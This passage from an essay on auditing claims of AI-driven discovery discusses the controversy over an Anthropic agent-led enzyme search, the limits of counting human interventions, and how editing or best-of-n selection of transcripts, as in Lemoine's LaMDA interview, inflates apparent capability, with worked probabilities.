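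The auditor could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the group first uploaded its findings, or plant artificial rows of repeats beside other reverse transcriptases in the database. Agents that report the planted repeats can find the pattern without having read about it, though this wouldn't prove that they found ART that way.

By October, Mestre considered a different explanation more likely. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says that the search probably involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He adds that he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his group's work. The molecular biologist Ilya Finkelstein notes in the same report that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author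 used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The authors' experience makes expert guidance plausible, but we can't tell how much of it reached the agents without seeing the instructions they were given.

### Counting interventions

For agents that work for hours at a time, a simpler measure is how often a person had to step in. The count is useful, but it treats restarting a crashed program the same as telling the agent which of two hypotheses to drop. An auditor should therefore keep the text of each intervention and code it like any other message.

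The count also leaves out help before and after the run. Even if nobody intervened in the enzyme search for 21 hours, people had chosen the type of enzyme and the five examples beforehand, and they did the laboratory work afterwards. Developers should also report interventions in failed runs, not only successful ones. Readers who know only that people stepped in during half of the successes can't judge whether the help was effective, because people may also have stepped in during nearly all of the failures.

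### Showing the best of many

Editing a transcript can remove the evidence needed to audit it. When Blake Lemoine published his interview with LaMDA in 2022, he explained that he and a colleague had joined several sessions into one conversation. They had reworded some of their own questions for readability and left LaMDA's replies unchanged, but hints from the user are in the questions. Early in the published version, Lemoine says he assumes that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true, so LaMDA's agreement can't count as spontaneous. Readers see only the edited version, so they can't tell what the original questions hinted at or what the discarded parts of the sessions contained.

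The effect of selection is easier to estimate. With n independent replies and a success rate of p for each, the chance of having at least one good reply to show is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In per cent:

| Success rate of one reply | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 18 | 63 |
| 5 | 23 | 64 | 99 |
| 20 | 67 | 99 | Almost 100 |

Choosing the best reply at every turn raises the chance of a flawless transcript far more than choosing the best of several whole conversations. If each of ten replies has an even chance of looking good, all ten will look good in about one conversation in 1,000. Someone who holds four whole conversations and shows the best one raises that chance to only 0.4 per cent. Someone who generates four versions of each reply and continues from the best raises it to (1 − 0.5⁴)¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. Both people generated 40 replies, and both can truthfully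 say that they didn't edit the model's text.

The calculation assumes that the person recognises a good reply, which may require expertise. It also works in reverse, to estimate p, the chance that a single reply is good. If a user reports that one reply in 20 was good, the simplest estimate is 5 per cent, however impressive that reply was.

Selecting a valid proof from a hundred attempts doesn't make it any less valid, but it does affect how often readers should expect the model to produce another, and who deserves credit for recognising the good attempt. In Anthropic's search, the agents themselves cut 3,500 candidates to 20, so they deserve the credit for that part of the selection. To judge how reliable their choices were, readers would also need to know what happened to the other 19.
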